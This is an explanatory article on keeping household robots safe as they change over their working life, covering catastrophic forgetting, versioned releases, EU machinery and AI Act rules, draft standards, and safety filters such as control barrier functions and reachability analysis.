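# Lifelong safety learning for deployed robots: updating safety behaviour over a robot's operating life

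## How a robot's safety behaviour can change after delivery

Lifelong safety learning is the part of robotics concerned with keeping a robot safe over its whole working life. Safety behaviour is what the robot does, or doesn't do, to avoid harm to people, property and itself, such as slowing down near a child or leaving a hot pan alone. A washing machine works in roughly the same way throughout its life, but a household robot that runs on learned behaviour may not, because its joints wear, the family buys new furniture, a baby arrives, and the maker sends new software. A test at delivery can show that the robot's safety behaviour was good enough for its body, surroundings and software at the time, but all three change afterwards.

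Factories handle much of robot safety by controlling the robot's surroundings. When BMW tried out a humanoid robot at its Spartanburg plant in 2025, it added safety barriers and partitions (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A family can't partition off a toddler at home, so more of the safety has to come from the robot itself.

### The parts of the system

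The policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into movements. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, describes one example. Its inputs are images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips, and the robot's sense of its own posture. Its outputs are commands to every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. A neural network, which is a very large set of numbers (its weights) that training adjusts, converts the inputs into the outputs. If the robot keeps away from the stairs, it does so because its training examples shaped the weights to produce that behaviour, not because the network contains a written rule about stairs.

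Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a large policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions. It is built on a model trained on images and text, which is useful because that model has already learned a lot about everyday objects, such as mugs and sofas, before it controls a robot. In *Helix*, Figure's first VLA, a slower part interprets the scene and the request, and a fast part converts the result into motion 200 times a second.

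A safety filter is a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks unsafe ones. If a proposed action would swing an arm through the spot where someone is standing, the filter slows or stops the arm. The filter relies on estimates of where the person is and how the robot's body will respond to a command, and either estimate can be wrong. A monitor watches the running robot and raises an alarm when failure or unfamiliar conditions seem likely. It does not change the robot's movement, so something else has to act on the alarm, perhaps an automatic stop or a person at a screen.

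The filter and the monitor both depend on a safety specification, which states what counts as unsafe and may be a formula, a list of rules or a learned model. Some parts of it apply everywhere, while local rules apply only in one home or for one person. NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, has examples of both. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the robot will not pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, and that owners can bar it from parts of the house. A limit like that may be a hard check in a filter or a habit that the policy learned in training. The owner could not tell which on delivery day, but the next round of training might change a learned habit while leaving a hard check in place.

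"The robot became less safe" can mean that its policy, its safety filter or its specification has changed. Suppose a robot carries laundry past a sleeping dog. If it used to steer around the dog and now steps over it, the policy has changed. If engineers have shortened the distance at which the filter halts the robot, the filter has changed, but the policy may be the same. If the dog has started to snap at the robot and the family now wants the robot out of the kitchen at feeding time, the specification has changed. A route through the kitchen at that time used to be acceptable and now violates the specification, even though the robot's software is the same.

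How cleanly engineers can keep these parts separate depends on how they build the robot. Mendez Mendez (2023), in *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making*, an essay for a robotics group at MIT, argues for systems made of many modules with interfaces designed by people. People could then write every safety-critical module, such as obstacle avoidance, and leave the robot to learn the rest, such as grasping. A robot with a single large network would have to update the whole network to learn to set the table, including the parts that wash dishes. The industry's best-known humanoids have since moved largely towards one network that runs from sensors to joints. Mendez Mendez anticipated the reason, acknowledging that end-to-end learning often gives better solutions where data is plentiful. But such a network has no separate module for obstacle avoidance, so anyone who wants to hold that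 behaviour fixed has to add something outside the policy.

### Where the changes come from

**Drift** is change over time in the robot's body, sensors or surroundings that makes earlier data less representative. For example, motors degrade and technicians swap sensors. Such changes can make a safety filter inadequate even if nobody has altered the filter itself. A machine moving at speed *v* with braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Figure's current humanoid, Figure 03, walks at up to 1.2 metres per second (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). Suppose it can brake at 3 metres per second squared when new. It then stops from that speed in 24 centimetres, so a filter that keeps a 30-centimetre margin is enough. If wear reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 36 centimetres, and the same filter can allow a collision.

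**New objects and people.** Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which introduced a VLA meant for homes outside its training data, describes unfamiliar surroundings as the biggest challenge in robotics, because every home has different things in different places and the robot must still work out how to do even a simple task there. Over a long enough period, one home can change so much that a robot faces the same problem without moving. A baby starts crawling on a floor where there used to be only toys, or a grandparent moves in with a walking frame. Some of these changes only require the robot to recognise something new, but others call for a rule that nobody had needed before.

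**The maker's software.** A software update can replace the network that controls a robot. The fast part of the original Helix controlled only the upper body, while its successor in Helix 02 moves the whole robot. Figure released Helix 2.5 in September 2026. It had started Helix 02 from an existing vision-language model but trained Helix 2.5 from random weights, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. (Strictly, that puts Helix 2.5 outside the definition of a VLA given above, though it is still a policy.) A network trained from random weights inherits no behaviour from the old one, so it must learn whatever caution the earlier version had from its own training data, and someone must check that it did. An update can also reach every robot of a model at once and, depending on the country, bring legal duties.

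**Corrections from users.** Users can change a robot's behaviour by correcting it, for example by saying "not there" or moving its arm. Corrections take little effort and are specific, but they are also ambiguous. "Don't touch that" might apply to one vase or all glass, and it might apply permanently or only for the next ten minutes. Corrections can also make a robot less safe. Someone annoyed that the robot waits at every doorway may teach it to stop waiting, and may not notice the danger until a child comes round the corner.

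A robot can change its own behaviour through practice, by trying variations on a task and keeping what works. Mendez Mendez describes a home assistant with no boundary between training and use. It learns from everything it meets, and its next chore tests what it has learned. This is a safety problem because the robot is experimenting in a kitchen with people in it. Mendez Mendez also imagines many such robots passing what they learn to a shared system. A habit learned in a house without children could then spread to robots in houses with children.

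Mendez Mendez concludes that makers have "no choice" but to let robots learn in the field, because training beforehand assumes that the world won't change. The premise is solid, but the proposed remedy is weaker.

Conditions change after a robot is delivered. The maker can respond by retraining the policy in its own laboratory and sending out a tested replacement, so that the robot does not have to learn in the customer's home.

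### Catastrophic forgetting, and why it can go unseen

Retraining, wherever it happens, can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learned behaviour when it trains on something new. For example, a robot might have learned to turn pan handles inward on the hob so that a small child cannot pull a pan down. The family then buys a new dishwasher, and the robot trains on a few hundred examples of loading it. Afterwards, the robot loads the dishwasher well but leaves pan handles sticking out over the edge of the hob.

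The dishwasher examples did not contradict the old habit, but training on them did nothing to preserve it. Let *L*_new be the network's error on the new examples and *L*_old its error on the old ones. Training on the new examples alone adjusts the weights to reduce *L*_new. Because both skills share the same weights, these adjustments can also raise *L*_old, and training does not correct the rise because *L*_old is not part of the calculation. How badly today's large policies forget has to be measured by experiment.

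A family may not notice that a retrained cooking robot has lost a safety habit, because dinner still gets cooked. People judge a chore by its result, and the result of a safety habit is mostly that an accident doesn't happen. A pan handle left over the edge of the hob does no harm until a child reaches for it. If a toddler walks up to the hob in one cooking session out of 200, and the maker tests the retrained robot over 100 sessions, there is about a 61% chance (0.995 to the power of 100) that no toddler appears during the test. Losing a habit can even improve the robot's score, since a robot that no longer waits for people to pass finishes sooner.

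Researchers on lifelong learning usually train a system on a sequence of tasks and then test it on all of them again. This would catch the problem with the pan handles only if someone had included pan handles in the tests. Mendez Mendez prefers to judge a robot by how well it handles its user's requests, which is a more realistic measure of usefulness. It is a worse measure of safety, because a robot asked to make dinner can fulfil the request and still leave the pan handles unsafe.

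### Home robots in late 2026

Most of this is not yet on the market. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) put shipments of humanoids at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. By comparison, industry uses some five million robots, most of them built for a single repetitive job. They describe the more versatile machines as glitchy, and calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

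Of the home robots, NEO has the most public detail about how it is supposed to improve. Salvador found 1X taking pre-orders in October 2026, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first US deliveries due that year. 1X's order page promises only "basic autonomy" at first. For chores the robot does not know, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee supervises it remotely, "to help it learn new abilities" and to get the job done. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes the employee wearing a virtual-reality headset and seeing and hearing the home through the robot. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. During a remote session, much of the safety behaviour comes from the operator's judgement. If the recording is later used as training data,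 the robot may pick up the operator's care or shortcuts.

A San Francisco company is offering humanoids as a home-cleaning service (Frandino, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Reuters, October 2026). The company is betting that humanoids can cope with the clutter that earlier automation couldn't handle.

The best numbers come from Figure. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced on September 17 that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without any new training. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese technology site behind 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model with the same task data but without pretraining on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, managed 9%. (Fox gives 8%.)

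Under the trials' strict rules, tidying counted only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. Figure used one fixed version of the model for each task and made no adjustments between homes. A trial failed if a human intervened for safety even once. As 腾讯科技 points out, the robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, so only the house and the objects in it were new to them.

A robot that copes better with an unfamiliar house on arrival needs to learn less there, so its maker can more easily leave the policy unchanged between releases. Helix 2.5 used half the task-specific data to match the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site. Yet 44% of trials failed, which gives the maker a strong commercial reason to collect more data wherever its robots go. That figure counts a toy left under the sofa and a robot that someone had to stop as the same kind of failure. Because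 the model was fixed, the trials could not show how cautious the robot would be after a year of wear and retraining.

Of these robots, only NEO is known to supply training data from customers' homes. Segal (2025), in *1X*, a profile for an investment research firm, reports that 1X trains its models on data from its robots in homes and offices, and 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told customers in effect that the more data they share, the better NEO will work. The company seems to take recordings from the house and send back a new model. In the headline of a press release, 1X claims that NEO is "Starting to Learn On Its Own", but the ability the release describes, generating actions across countless scenarios, does not require a robot's weights to change in the home. Figure's known sources of training data are different. Index consists of recorded human activity, and Figure's *Project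 Go-Big* describes pretraining on video of people, with help from a property company that owns more than 100,000 residential units. The 30 rented houses were used for a test and provided no training data. It is not known whether the San Francisco cleaners learn from the homes they clean.

Developers and researchers can combine four main approaches to keeping robots safe as they change. The first changes safety behaviour only through tested releases, where a release is permission for an updated robot to operate physically under stated conditions. The second lets the policy learn on the job but places a fixed safety filter between it and the motors. The third trains the policy in ways meant to preserve safe behaviour while it learns new skills. The fourth teaches the robot the rules of each home, on the view that much of what counts as unsafe depends on who lives there.

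## Keeping safety behaviour fixed between tested releases

The simplest of the four approaches is to stop the robot from learning in the home. The maker trains the policy centrally, tests it together with the safety filter, the monitor and the safety specification, and installs them all as one numbered version. The robot runs that version until the maker releases another. It can still store facts, such as the layout of the flat or where the family keeps the mugs, but nothing that happens in the home changes its weights or its safety limits.

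### Why fix the behaviour at all

A test result describes only the version that the maker tested. Suppose a robot running version 12 of its software stops in time in all 500 staged encounters with a child-sized dummy. Those encounters are evidence about a customer's robot that also runs version 12, at least where the home resembles the test site. But if the customer's robot has adjusted its own weights every night since delivery, it no longer runs the policy that the maker tested.

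When robots run the same version, their experience can also be pooled as evidence about its safety. Ten thousand robots running one version for 30 days provide 300,000 robot-days of experience with it. If each robot learns separately, there are soon 10,000 different policies with 30 days of experience each, and a month without incidents on one robot is much weaker evidence that another robot is safe.

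After an accident, investigators can load the version the robot was running onto a test robot, feed it the recorded camera images and joint readings, and check whether it makes the same movement. Many VLAs generate movements from random noise, so the investigators also need the random numbers from that moment. If the policy had kept learning after release, they would also need a copy of its weights from the moment of the accident, and a repair that works on that copy might not work on any other robot. Numbered versions also let the maker return to an earlier version when a new one turns out badly.

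Part of this reasoning is already law in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery safety, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. This restriction is much narrower than a complete freeze, since a robot that could not teach itself to pass closer to a toddler could still learn a neater way to fold towels.

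### One update from start to finish

Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in homes, and some keep catching the straps of bags hanging on chairs and pulling the chairs over.

A maker has to learn about a fault before it can fix it. Robots record far more video than anyone can send or watch, so a maker would normally collect short clips around certain triggers, such as an intervention by the safety filter, an alarm from the monitor or an owner pressing stop. The choice of triggers therefore largely determines which faults the next version can fix. If a chair falls behind the robot and nothing triggers a recording, the maker learns about it only when somebody complains.

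Engineers then retrain the policy centrally. They add to the earlier training data examples of bags and straps, some recorded in homes and some staged in a laboratory. They may start from the existing weights or, as Figure did with Helix 2.5, from random ones. When training ends, they freeze the weights and give the candidate a version number, such as 13.

Next come regression tests, in which engineers repeat old tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Version 13 has to deal with bag straps, but it also has to turn pan handles inward, stop at the top of the stairs and wait at doorways, as version 12 did. Staged tests avoid the problem of the toddler who never turns up during ordinary cooking, because the testers can put a dummy beside the hob every time. Each accident or near miss in the field should add a test to the collection. The engineers also have to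 test the whole set together, since a policy that moves slightly faster can make an unchanged filter act too late. (How many trials a safety claim needs is a statistical question with some discouraging answers.)

A careful maker then sends version 13 to a small part of the fleet. If the new version has a fault that makes a robot drop a plate once every 100 robot-days, 100 robots will drop about seven plates in a week. If the maker had updated all 10,000 at once, they would have dropped about 700. A staged rollout limits the damage from common faults, but it is unlikely to reveal rare ones. A fault that appears once in 100,000 robot-days has less than a 1% chance of showing up in that first week, but it will appear about every ten days once the whole fleet has version 13.

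If something goes wrong, the maker can roll back by reinstalling version 12. It has to restore the whole set, because nobody has tested version 12's policy with version 13's filter. The old version must also still suit the robot. If a technician has since fitted a new type of hand camera, version 12 may never have run with it. Rolling back also removes version 13's fix, so the chairs will start falling over again.

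Figure's trial in 30 rented homes resembled one step of this cycle, but a safety test for a release would also have to compare how cautiously robots act with the new model and with the old one.

### What "self-evolving behaviour" means in machinery law

The European Union's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Makers can assess most machinery themselves, but they must follow a stricter procedure for certain riskier categories. Two of these categories concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety ...". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machinery with such systems built in. According to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, a third party should assess these systems.

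The regulation's main list of 38 definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025) describes considerable debate over the phrase among AI practitioners and legal experts, and argues that it covers far more than many technologists might assume.

On a narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if the system keeps changing itself after sale. This is the most natural meaning of the words, and it fits the rest of the text, where the European Union requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour and refers to a machine's "learning phase". A person detector whose weights the maker fixes after training it in the laboratory would fall outside the category.

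On a broad reading, the category includes any safety function that comes from machine learning, whether or not the learning has stopped. The recitals support this reading. They justify third-party assessment by citing these systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a network with fixed weights is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. The recitals also exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A fixed network meets the first condition, but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed its function line by line.

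The narrow reading fits the wording better but the stated reasons less well, so a maker who relies on it risks an assessor or a court disagreeing. Even under the narrow reading, some designs are hard to classify. For example, a VLA with fixed weights may behave differently each month because it consults a growing file of notes about the household, such as "leave the study door open".

The words "ensuring safety functions" also limit the third-party category. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Suppose a robot's policy learns to load dishwashers, and a separate filter written in conventional code stops the arm near people. If the maker relies on the filter for protection, the policy does not perform a safety function, so it could keep learning in the home without bringing the robot into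 the third-party category. For built-in systems, the entry covers only the systems that perform safety functions, so even a learned filter would not bring the whole robot under third-party assessment.

This division suits makers but fits household robots badly. A policy that turns pan handles inward reduces the risk of a scald. If the maker lists this behaviour as a protective measure in its risk assessment, there is a good argument that the policy performs a safety function. If the maker never mentions it, the policy may not count as performing one, yet the family loses the same protection if retraining erases the behaviour.

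The same regulation imposes other duties whether or not a third party is involved. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and must collect evidence of changes to that software. A log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years. For machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the European Union also requires that the control system not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for a year. These records would contain much of what investigators need to reconstruct an accident, but authorities may request them only to check conformity with the law.

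An update can require a new conformity assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification", which must meet several conditions. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. An unplanned update that made a robot walk faster, so that it needed another proximity sensor and a new stopping system, would probably qualify. An update that made a robot stop turning pan handles inward might not, because it would increase a risk but might not require a new guard.

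Planned updates fall outside the definition, but the maker is still responsible for them. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the maker foresees at the time of sale. It is less clear how much the maker has to foresee. If a maker says only that it will retrain the policy every quarter, an assessor cannot tell what the robot will do after the fourth update.

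All of this assumes that the regulation applies to home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that EU laws on low-voltage electrical products or radio equipment already cover. The recitals give a washing machine with Wi-Fi as an example. The regulation does not define "household appliance", so a maker could argue that a humanoid that folds laundry is one. The opposing argument is that a walking machine with two arms presents hazards that nobody had in mind when drafting the exclusion. If the maker is right, the debate over "self-evolving behaviour" does not affect its product.

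### Planned changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with systems that keep learning after sale. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used for safety in regulated products. As passed in 2024, the Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies such a system. But under Article 43(4), changes that come from continued learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider (the Act's term for the maker) described in the documents for the first assessment how the system and its performance would change.

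For a robot, such a plan might allow a person detector to retrain each month on images from the home, provided that it misses no more people than before in a fixed test and that no other part changes. The assessor would approve these limits instead of a single set of weights. This compromise between a complete freeze and unrestricted learning only works if the maker can state the limits precisely enough to check them.

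Article 15(4) of the Act also requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs distort the data it later learns from. A robot that stops waiting at doorways could enter such a loop. On most days nobody comes round the corner, so waiting appears unnecessary in most of its new examples.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems, is 2 December 2027. The regulation also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, so only a few of the Act's articles, not including Articles 15 and 43, apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a summary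 by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, a machinery maker will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The Commission must restore the AI requirements by adding them to the machinery regulation through secondary legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. The European Union lists the parts of the AI Act that this legislation has to reflect, including the section with the rule on feedback loops and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 43, which contains the exception for planned changes. Unless the Commission adds something similar, machinery makers who want their robots to learn in the field will have to rely on the looser wording "foreseen or planned" in the machinery regulation. For about 18 months after January 2027, the machinery regulation's own provisions on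 learning will apply without the additional AI requirements.

Different rules could apply to a home robot that counts as a household appliance. The EU's law on radio equipment is still in Section A, so the AI Act could apply directly to a robot with Wi-Fi if it qualifies as high-risk. Its maker could then use the exception for planned changes. The same humanoid could therefore be subject to different update rules in a hotel than in a flat.

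The AI Act's transitional rule also gives makers a reason to avoid major design changes. High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The European Union extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays unchanged. The exemption spares makers the cost of reassessing old products, but it also lets a maker who knows of a weakness that only a major redesign would fix avoid new obligations by not fixing it.

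### Two unfinished standards

Laws like these set general goals, and makers usually turn to technical standards for the details. If a maker follows a standard that the EU has recognised for the purpose, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A maker may use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough.

The main standard for robots outside factories is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. In mid-2026 the second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase. Some companies were already treating it as finished. The testing company Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, for example, advertises a webinar on the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard".

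The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024 has new clauses on cybersecurity and data protection. It also has a clause headed "Autonomous decisions and actions", which takes up less than two pages of a document of more than 120. None of the draft's headings mentions learning, retraining or software updates. The draft does cover durability, and an annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance, so it covers brake wear more visibly than changes to a robot's policy. It is primarily about human safety, so harm to pets and damage to household objects are mostly outside its scope.

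A separate standard for household robots, IEC 63682, is at an earlier stage. BSI released the British draft, *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), for comment in January. VDE (2026), the German association for electrical engineering, published a version based on the committee draft for vote and accepted objections until 15 July. The standard belongs to the family for household electrical appliances and covers the reasonably foreseeable hazards of robotic technology in them. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, adds that it covers appliances for indoor use. The published scope gives voltage limits but does not mention learning.

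Neither draft's published outline therefore gives makers a detailed, agreed procedure for deciding whether version 13 is as safe as version 12. Research has not produced one either. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies covered physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, and fewer covered standards or cybersecurity.

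### Wear, new circumstances and waiting for a repair

A fixed version keeps the robot's software the same, but the robot and the home still change. In the earlier braking example, a robot that walks at 1.2 metres per second with a 30-centimetre margin can stop in time only if it brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared or more. The maker can calculate this limit before delivery and tell technicians to replace the brakes before wear reduces their braking to that level. The European Union already requires instructions to list the inspections needed for safety and, where appropriate, the parts that wear and when to replace them.

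The maker could also let the robot measure its own braking and adjust its speed. The highest safe speed is √(2*ad*), where *a* is the braking deceleration and *d* is the margin. If wear reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the filter would limit the robot to just under 1.1 metres per second. The robot's behaviour has changed since delivery, but it has not learned anything, because it still uses the formula that the maker tested together with the sensor that supplies *a*. Much of the adaptation to wear could work this way, so a freeze is less restrictive than it sounds.

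It is much harder to write a formula for a grandparent who moves in with a walking frame. If the training data included few walking frames, a robot running version 12 will pass too close to the grandparent's every day until a later version corrects this. The maker can provide settings for some of these changes, such as NEO's barred rooms, but it has to anticipate them, and homes differ in ways it may not expect.

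Fixing behaviour between releases also means that faults the maker already knows about remain until the next release. Suppose each of the 10,000 robots meets a bag strap in a dangerous position once every 100 days, which is about 100 encounters a day across the fleet. If the next release is 12 weeks away, there will be about 8,400 more encounters before the repair arrives. If each robot learned at home instead, some might stop catching straps within days, but others might learn something worse.

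While the maker prepares the repair, it can send out a restriction, such as a rule that robots must stay half a metre away from chairs with bags on them, or it can switch off the affected chore. A restriction is usually easier to test than a new skill because it removes actions instead of adding them, but it still needs a test. For example, a robot that is ordered to stay out of the kitchen while it is carrying a pan of boiling water needs a safe place to put the pan.

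More frequent releases would shorten the wait but leave less time for testing. If testing takes six of the 12 weeks, cutting it to three would avoid about 2,100 encounters with bag straps, but it would also make version 13 more likely to reach homes with an undiscovered fault. The right choice depends on how serious the known fault is and how many faults testers usually find in the last three weeks, which a maker can only learn by keeping records of its own releases. The owner of the first robot to pull over a chair could show the robot the strap that same evening, but the robot's behaviour would not change until version 13 arrived.

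## Letting the robot learn behind a fixed safety filter

The second approach lets the robot learn from its owner that same evening. The policy keeps learning in the home, but every movement must pass a safety filter that does not learn. The maker tests the filter and installs it through a release. The policy can then retrain every night, because the movements it proposes the next morning must still pass the same check.

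A fixed safety filter may let a robot keep learning safely because it checks actions regardless of their source. A command to swing the arm through the spot where someone is standing is equally dangerous whether it comes from version 12 of the software, a network that retrained overnight or a person with a joystick. A research project at Carnegie Mellon University proposes adding "safe guardians" of this kind to robots that already have controllers, because nobody can fully anticipate what a robot will encounter in its lifetime. Separating learning from safety also fits the EU's machinery regulation, which sets less strict requirements for a learning policy if something else performs the safety function.

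The filter must check whether the robot will still be able to avoid failure after its next movement, not only whether that movement will cause a collision. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes how an action that breaks no rule now can put the robot in a state where it can no longer avoid failure. The robot in the earlier braking example needs 24 centimetres to stop from 1.2 metres per second, so if it is walking at that speed towards a wall 20 centimetres away, it can't stop in time. Filters differ mainly in how they predict such failures.

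### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula, *h*, that measures the robot's margin of safety. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s, which requires only that *h* not be falling when the system is at the boundary. The modern condition applies everywhere:

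d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose a robot should stay at least half a metre from a person. Let *d* be the distance between them in metres, and let *h* = *d* − 0.5. The simplest condition is that d*h*/d*t* must be at least −*h* per second. A robot approaching at *v* metres per second reduces *d* by *v* every second, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *d* − 0.5. At 2 metres the cap is 1.5 metres per second, which is faster than Figure 03 can walk, so the filter does nothing. At 0.7 metres the cap is 0.2 metres per second. A robot that could follow the cap from 2 metres would be 1.05 metres from the person after one second and 0.57 metres after three, and it would never reach half a metre.

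The person's movement counts too. If someone 0.7 metres away steps towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot has to back away at at least 0.8 metres per second. If the person is only 0.4 metres away, *h* is −0.1 and the gap has to grow by at least 0.1 metres per second. Ames and colleagues stress this requirement to recover because noise and modelling errors will sometimes push a real robot over the boundary, and the same condition brings it back.

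Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to what the policy proposed. It solves

minimise ½‖*u* − *k*(*x*)‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where *x* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *k*(*x*) is the policy's command and *u* is the command that goes to the motors. If the policy proposes 1 metre per second straight at someone 0.7 metres away, the robot moves at 0.2. If it proposes stepping back, the filter changes nothing.

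All of this relies on a correct value of *d*. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too far, a person at 0.7 metres appears to be at 1 metre, and the cap rises from 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second. The robot would also keep creeping forward until it was nearly 0.2 metres away. A designer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres can subtract that much from every reading. But the robot will then stop 0.8 metres away whenever the sensor is accurate, an awkward distance for handing someone a cup of tea.

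### Reachability: when it is already too late

The formula *d* − 0.5 doesn't account for momentum, so the designer has to make sure separately that the robot can slow down as fast as the cap requires. Reachability analysis does account for momentum. The designer defines the failures, such as a collision or a broken glass, and a computer works out every state from which failure is unavoidable. The filter then has to keep the robot out of this larger set of states.

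*CrossSafe* (2026), which extends such filters across different robot bodies, defines the value of a state *s* as

*V*(*s*) = sup over policies of the lowest *h* along the way.

In words, act as well as possible from *s* onwards and note the smallest margin that occurs. For the robot walking towards the wall, *h* is just the distance to it. At 20 centimetres *h* is still positive, but *V* is 20 − 24 = −4 centimetres, because even the best braking ends in a collision. At 30 centimetres *V* is +6. To calculate *V* in general, a computer repeatedly applies

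*V*(*s*) = min{ *h*(*s*), max over actions of *V*(next state) }

until the values settle. A simple filter lets the policy act while *V* stays above a small threshold, and otherwise takes the action that leads to the highest *V*.

The calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 possible values each for distance and speed, there are 10,000 states to fill in. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, which makes 100¹⁴, or 10²⁸, states. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives this growth as a reason to learn a filter from data. A learned filter loses the guarantee, because its *V* is an estimate that may be wrong in the states the training data covered badly.

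### Shields built from logical rules

Some household rules are not about distance. For example, a robot that has lit the hob might have to be in the kitchen whenever the hob is on and nobody else is there. A shield enforces a rule like this by allowing only actions that can't lead to a violation. Building a shield typically requires an abstract model of the environment, which is a simplified list of situations and what can follow from each (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, *SAFEADAPT*, 2026).

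Here the list has eight situations, since the robot is in or out of the kitchen, the hob it lit is on or off, and another person is present or absent. Only one breaks the rule, the one where the hob is on and both the robot and the other person are out of the kitchen. A computer then works backwards from that situation. It also forbids the situation where the robot is out, the hob is on and a person is present, because that person could leave at any moment. It forbids no others, because a robot in the kitchen can always stay there or turn the hob off. The resulting shield blocks the robot from leaving whenever its hob is on, even if someone is standing at the cooker.

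That last restriction may annoy the person at the cooker. The designer could remove it by assuming that people always tell the robot before they leave. The mathematics would still be sound under that assumption, but the kitchen would be less safe. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of self-improving robots, *Who Improves the Robot?*, that a shield's designer can check whether the robot's available controls can satisfy the rules at all. It is better to discover conflicting rules during this check than while the robot is in use.

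### Switching to a backup controller

A designer who can't calculate every safe state may still know one reliably safe manoeuvre. A wheeled robot might brake to a halt. A walking robot falls over if it cuts the power, so its backup might be to put both feet down and stand. The filter lets the policy act only while the robot could still switch to this backup controller and reach a safe resting state without an accident on the way.

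*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre. Suppose a robot is about to cross a hallway in front of someone walking towards it, and it needs one second to get clear. Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could follow its policy for one more control step and then stop safely. Stopping then would leave it in the person's path, so the filter triggers the backup immediately and the robot waits. Gatekeeper tries different switching times and finds that the robot can continue for a second and stop on the far side. It therefore lets the robot cross, which is safe if it has predicted the person's movement correctly. Backup CBF uses the backup manoeuvre to define a barrier function, then adjusts the policy's command as little as possible.

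Kim and colleagues argue that these filters are overcautious largely because the filters test whether the backup would be safe, even though the robot may never need it and the policy's own plan may be fine. In a home, a filter that stops the robot unnecessarily twenty times a day gives the owner a reason to want it switched off.

### Results on real robots

Recent experiments have added safety filters to VLAs that had not been trained to avoid obstacles. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds the barrier function *h* directly from depth-camera and laser-scanner data. The software divides the space around a robot arm into small cubes, marks the occupied ones, and solves an equation that makes *h* zero on every surface and positive in free space. It applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object it holds. The VLA plans ten times a second,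 and the filter corrects the motion 150 times a second.

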